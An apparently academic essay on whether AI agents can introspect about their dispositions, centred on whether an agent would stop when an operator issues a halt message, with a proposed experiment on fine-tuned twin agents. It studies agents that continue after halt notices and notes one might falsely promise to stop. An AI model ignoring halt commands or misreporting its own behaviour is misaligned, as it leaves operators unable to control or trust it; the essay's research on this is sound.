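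Peterson tries to solve this problem by arguing that not all desires are dispositions. He says some involve a felt attraction, which would explain how a motorist stranded in the desert knows he wants water without watching himself look for it. This doesn't help with the question of whether the agent would halt, which is about a disposition however one classifies desires.

### What people know about their own dispositions

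Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), denied that people inspect their dispositions. He held that people learn about themselves in much the same way as they learn about others, by noticing what they say and do, but have more evidence about themselves. As Peterson notes, Ryle also took a disposition such as solubility to be nothing more than the fact that the object would dissolve in water. If so, a disposition involves nothing further that anyone could inspect.

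An agent that followed Ryle's method would read the logs of its past tasks. Many agents start each task with no memory of earlier ones, so a developer who has kept the logs has more of this evidence than the agent does. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, a separate model used such records at least as well as the models that the records described.

Gareth Evans proposed a different method for finding out what one believes in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who wants to know whether they believe there will be a third world war thinks about international politics and decides whether there will be one, rather than searching their mind for the belief. The agent could answer the question about halting the same way, by considering whether an agent ought to stop when an operator tells it to. It would probably conclude that it should, and answer yes.

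If an agent answered whether it would obey a halt message by considering whether it should, the answer would reveal what it judges to be right, which may differ from what it would do. People who sincerely believe that they should get up at six often stay in bed. Evans's method works for beliefs because people also form beliefs by considering the evidence, but considering whether to obey a halt message does not necessarily use the weights that produce the agent's response to one.

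People are not always good at predicting their own conduct. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students at Cornell University whether they would buy a daffodil in an upcoming charity sale. About 83 percent said they would, and on average they expected 56 percent of other students to do so. Only 43 percent bought one. The students overestimated themselves by 40 percentage points and others by 13, so in this case their general knowledge of students was a better guide than what they knew about themselves. People like to claim generosity, and they may well predict duller habits more accurately. But an AI agent's prediction that it would stop on command may be inflated in a similar way, because its developers would like to hear it.

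### Why reading the weights would not be enough

A forward pass never receives the weights as data, but giving an agent its own weight file would not give it direct access to its dispositions. The weights are only the basis of those dispositions. An agent that had read them would still have to work out how it would respond to a halt message, just as a chemist who knows a crystal's structure still has to work out what water would do to it.

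Writing out the weights of a 70-billion-weight model would take about 210 billion tokens, at three tokens per number. A model that can read a million tokens at once would see less than 1/200,000 of the file. Processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, so working out the response to a 20,000-token record of an interrupted task would take about 2.8 quadrillion operations. Computers routinely do this by running the agent on the record, which shows whether the agent stops without anyone having to read the weights.

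In the pair of small networks, looking at the weight v was enough because we already knew what the rest of the network did. Better methods for analyzing networks might one day provide a similar shortcut for large models by summarizing them. But the agent would have no special advantage in using these methods, since anyone with the weights file could produce the same summary.

Even a complete analysis of the weights would not show how often the agent stops overall, because that depends on the mix of tasks it is given, which the weights don't contain. Suppose the agent stops 99 percent of the time while copying files and 60 percent of the time while moving a database. It would stop about 95 percent of the time for a customer whose work is nine-tenths copying and one-tenth moving databases, but about 64 percent of the time for a customer with the opposite mix.

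### Competing definitions of introspection

Researchers who study language models disagree about which routes to a correct answer count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) use a permissive definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two. When they asked a Gemini model to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. They attributed this claim to imitation of human writers. But they counted it as introspection when Gemini correctly judged that its sampling temperature was low, because the temperature had affected its text and the text had affected its judgment.

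A disposition can cause a report very indirectly. If a developer staged interruptions, found that the agent stopped, and trained it to say so, the disposition would be among the causes of the agent's report. Comșa and Shanahan exclude such cases by also requiring that the report be based on the model's internal activity at the time it reports.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* rejects this definition with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then correctly say whether they have a fever, but intuitively this isn't introspection. The paper also tested how robust the link was between a model's sampling temperature and its report of that temperature in Comșa and Shanahan's example. Four models nearly always called their temperature high after writing a sentence that was meant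 to be crazy, and low after writing a factual one, whatever the setting was.

The paper's definition of introspection requires a process that gives more reliable information about a model's internal states than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge. An agent's answer about halting could meet this definition and still be much less reliable than staged tests. Asking the agent might use 100 tokens, while fifty staged tasks of 20,000 tokens each would use a million. The answer would only have to be more reliable than what an outsider could find out with 100 tokens.

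Binder and colleagues require knowledge that the model could not have derived from its training data, and *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* requires an advantage over a near-identical model. Naphade and colleagues ask whether the model can compute a property of its policy directly, without written reasoning. They include properties that emerge only over long outputs, which would cover stopping. But their formula applies the policy to the text in front of the model, which is the wrong text for a question about stopping.

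Singh and colleagues set the most demanding standard by requiring a second-order representation, in which the model represents its own state as a state. Their counterexample to easier standards is an imagined rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule would be accurate and its output would depend on the activations, but it wouldn't represent anything as a state of the model.

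The definitions give different verdicts on three ways in which the agent could arrive at a correct answer about halting:

| What the definition requires | Recalling a true sentence from training | Silently simulating a described interruption | Writing out a mock interruption and reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causal link from state to report | No | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge that the training data could not supply | No | Yes | Unclear |
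| An advantage over outsiders at equal cost | If outsiders lack the sentence | If no equally cheap method does as well | No |
| Direct computation of the policy | No | Yes | No |
| A second-order representation | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself |

Surprisingly, the equal-cost definition seems to count recall as direct access. If a developer privately trained the agent to say something true about itself, the agent could repeat it with very little computation, and an outsider without special knowledge could not match it. This seems to qualify because the definition compares how well different processes work, without restricting what kind of process the model uses.

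### Four tests

The accounts above suggest four tests for a report about a disposition:

1. The report changes when the disposition changes.
2. It does so without a description of the situation.
3. No learned description explains it.
4. It is more accurate than the prediction of an informed outsider.

Comșa and Shanahan's causal link leads to the first test, because accuracy alone can't establish such a link.

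The second condition is needed because of Goldman's problem. If the question includes the half-finished task and the halt message, the agent can respond to them as it would in a real task, and its answer can be explained without showing how a present state could reveal what would happen elsewhere. A question has to mention its subject, so "without a description" can only mean that the question contains nothing that would set off the behavior. An experimenter can check this by inserting the question into a real task as a message. If agents that obey halt messages stop when they read it, the question is triggering the behavior.

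Gemini's claim that it had read its poem aloud shows why learned descriptions must be ruled out. Zakharova gives another reason in *Missing the Subject*. She argues that genuine introspection leaves no room for mistakes about whose state it concerns, so someone who introspects on a pain cannot be wrong about whether the pain is their own. A language model's self-reports, she says, rely on textual information that could equally support a judgment about another system. An agent that has read about how an earlier version of itself responded to halt messages could make this mistake by accurately describing the earlier model instead of itself.

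The comparison with an outsider comes from work on privileged access, and its result depends on who the outsider is. Off-the-shelf models could not guess the preferences that Plunkett and colleagues' models reported, but Singh and colleagues point out that an observer who had watched those models make choices could have estimated them. They also note that a model has an advantage over another model in explaining its own activations, because the other model would first have to translate them into its own internal format. The most informative outsider is therefore a near-identical copy of the agent that has the same records but not the disposition.

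Here is how each route does on the four tests, according to the experiments described so far:

| Route | Follows a change in the disposition | Works without a description | Not explained by a learned description | Beats an informed outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an injected concept | Does not concern a disposition | Does not apply | Yes | Beats a reader of the text, but not always a probe |
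| A trace in the activations | Yes, for simple habits | Yes, for simple habits | Partly | Untested |
| Self-simulation | Yes, for short responses | No | Mostly | Beats a different model, but no evidence against a near-twin |
| Learned self-description | Only if training changes both | Yes | No | No clear advantage |
| Training to report | Often, for implanted behaviors | Sometimes | Partly | Slightly, in one benchmark |

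Lederman and Mahowald think Lindsey's concept-injection experiment demonstrates privileged access. That is fair if the model is compared with an outsider who sees only the conversation. But Lindsey writes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that failures of introspection "remain the norm".

A model that reports a disposition by detecting its trace in the activations comes closest to having direct access, although causal bypassing could explain the reports. An outside investigator can also find such a trace, as one did in most of Minder and colleagues' models, so the model's own report might not add anything.

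Training to report rules out learned descriptions only partly, because some of the tested models had learned their behavior from documents that describe it.

None of the four tests establishes a second-order representation. Singh and colleagues argue that no measure of accuracy could do so, since a simple detector and a genuine monitor can give identical reports. They would instead check whether a state that represents "I carry on after a halt message" becomes active across different kinds of halt message, and whether the model uses it for more than answering questions. For instance, an agent that carries on might advise its operator to install a hard cutoff before giving it a risky task. They would also check whether what the state represents can be separated from the cue that activates it.

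### An experiment with pairs of agents

No published experiment described so far applies all four tests to one trigger-conditioned behavior. An experiment could do so with pairs of agents, or twins, that respond in opposite ways to a halt notice and are otherwise as alike as possible. It would go as follows:

1. Choose an agent and a form of halt notice, such as a line from the operator in a tool's output, to which the agent responds by stopping about half the time.
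2. Write pairs of task records that are identical up to the notice. In one record the agent stops, and in the other it issues its next command. No record says anything about how the agent treats halt notices in general.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the agent on the records that end with stopping and another copy on the records that end with carrying on.
4. Stage new interruptions. Keep the pair if one twin stops at least 95 percent of the time, the other stops at most 5 percent of the time, and both behave alike when no notice arrives.
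5. In a new conversation, ask each twin many times, "Would you stop if an operator told you to halt midway through a task?"
6. Ask again with a detailed description of an interruption, and then with the full record of one.

If both twins are trained from an agent that stops half the time, training has to shift their behavior by equal amounts. Their answers should therefore not differ merely because training changed one twin more than the other.

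Suppose the experimenters make 40 pairs, using different tasks, wordings and random seeds. They score a pair as correct if the twin that stops says yes more often than the twin that carries on. One pair would prove nothing, however many times they asked, because fine-tuning nearly always shifts the rate of "yes" a little, and the shift has an even chance of being in the right direction. With 40 pairs, 27 or more would be correct by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

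One control that would help to interpret a positive result is a second set of pairs, trained with a penalty for any change to the original agent's activations on questions about halting. If the penalty worked perfectly, the two-network argument implies that these pairs would score 50 percent, so a higher score would mean that a trace remained or that the experiment contained a mistake. This set would also show whether an agent can pass the test with the detailed description or the full record even when the short question reveals nothing.

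The twins would start with the same stored description of how they respond to being halted, because they come from the same agent and no record describes a general policy. But a twin might form a new description as a side effect of its training. To check for this, the experimenters could reverse each twin's behavior with a second adapter in different layers and repeat the question. A description left over from the first round would probably persist, at least in some pairs. If the answers followed the behavior both times, causal bypassing would also be less likely, since two different changes to the weights would each have to shift the answers in the right direction.

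For the outside predictions, the experimenters could give the original agent twenty logs of uninterrupted tasks from each twin and ask it which twin would stop. They could also train a linear probe on the activations of some pairs of twins and test it on other pairs. Finally, they would ask each twin whether other companies' agents would stop.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The twins give the same answers even when they see the full record | Their reports do not use the weights that produce the behavior |
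| Their answers differ correctly only with a detailed description or the full record | They simulate the situation |
| Their answers to the short question differ correctly, but an outsider does as well | Training left clues that others can use |
| Their answers to the short question differ correctly, but they say the same about other agents | Training changed what they say about stopping in general |
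| Their answers differ correctly only about themselves, follow a reversal of the behavior and are more accurate than any outsider's | The reports pass all four tests |
| Their answers differ reliably in the wrong direction | The reports depend on the training but misdescribe its effect |

The last result could arise if training a twin to continue after a halt notice also made it more likely to give pleasing answers, such as a promise to stop. A developer could still learn from these answers by treating a promise to stop as evidence that the twin would continue.

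Because the twins' training would be narrow and uniform, it would probably leave a trace that a probe can detect, and the twins might not outperform the probe. If they passed all four tests, that would show direct access in a practical sense, for one disposition and one kind of training. The experimenters could also look for a second-order representation by letting each twin choose the safeguards for its next task and checking whether the twin that carries on chooses a hard cutoff more often.

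If the twins failed on the short question, the result would be harder to generalize, because a larger model, or the same model trained differently, might succeed. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment on several models before drawing a conclusion about language models in general.

### Whether "direct" is the right standard

A critic could object that people would not pass these tests either. Comșa and Shanahan describe a family of theories in which people understand their own minds by the same means as they understand other people's. These means might include explaining recent conduct after the fact, simulating likely behavior, or talking a situation through in their heads. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, whom Singh and colleagues cite, defends a theory of this kind. Whether people use the same means even to predict behavior is an open question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's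 *Folk Psychology as a Theory* says that people may turn out to use quite distinct mechanisms for predicting themselves and others, but does not try to settle the matter.

Someone who has never had to evacuate a building may wonder whether they would leave their laptop behind. They could imagine the alarm and notice an urge to grab the laptop, which requires a description of the situation. They could remember once going back for an umbrella, which is evidence a friend could also have. Or they could rely on a learned description of themselves, such as being sensible. If people have only these methods, it would be odd to say that a language model lacks self-knowledge because it has nothing better.

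Even if a forward pass can't read its own weights, that isn't a defect peculiar to language models, since nobody supposes that people read their synapses. Singh and colleagues accept that a model could more easily meet an inferential standard of introspection, and say they are criticizing claims of a dedicated capacity for inspecting internal states. Developers mainly need to know whether a model's report changes with the disposition, and how accurate the report is compared with the alternatives. An agent that reliably predicted its response to a halt message by simulating one would be useful even though it failed the test of direct access that excludes descriptions.

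But the comparison with people does not make the agent's reports any more accurate. People who infer their dispositions can usually draw on years of their own behavior, some of which they remember, while the agent's inferences may rest mostly on text about other systems. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* argues that introspection would be valuable because it would let developers bypass external evaluators. If the agent only infers what it would do from evidence that an evaluator also has, the developer might as well ask the evaluator, who has less reason to give a flattering answer.

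Another difference is that when a person says "I would stop", the statement can be partly a commitment. They may remember it when the time comes and stop because they said they would. Zakharova argues that current language models lack the psychological continuity that a persisting subject needs. Even if that general claim is wrong, an agent that answers the question in one conversation and starts its task in another usually has no record of what it said. A developer could copy the answer into the agent's instructions, which might make the agent more likely to stop. But the answer would then be helping to produce the behavior, and would no longer be evidence of what the agent would have done without it.
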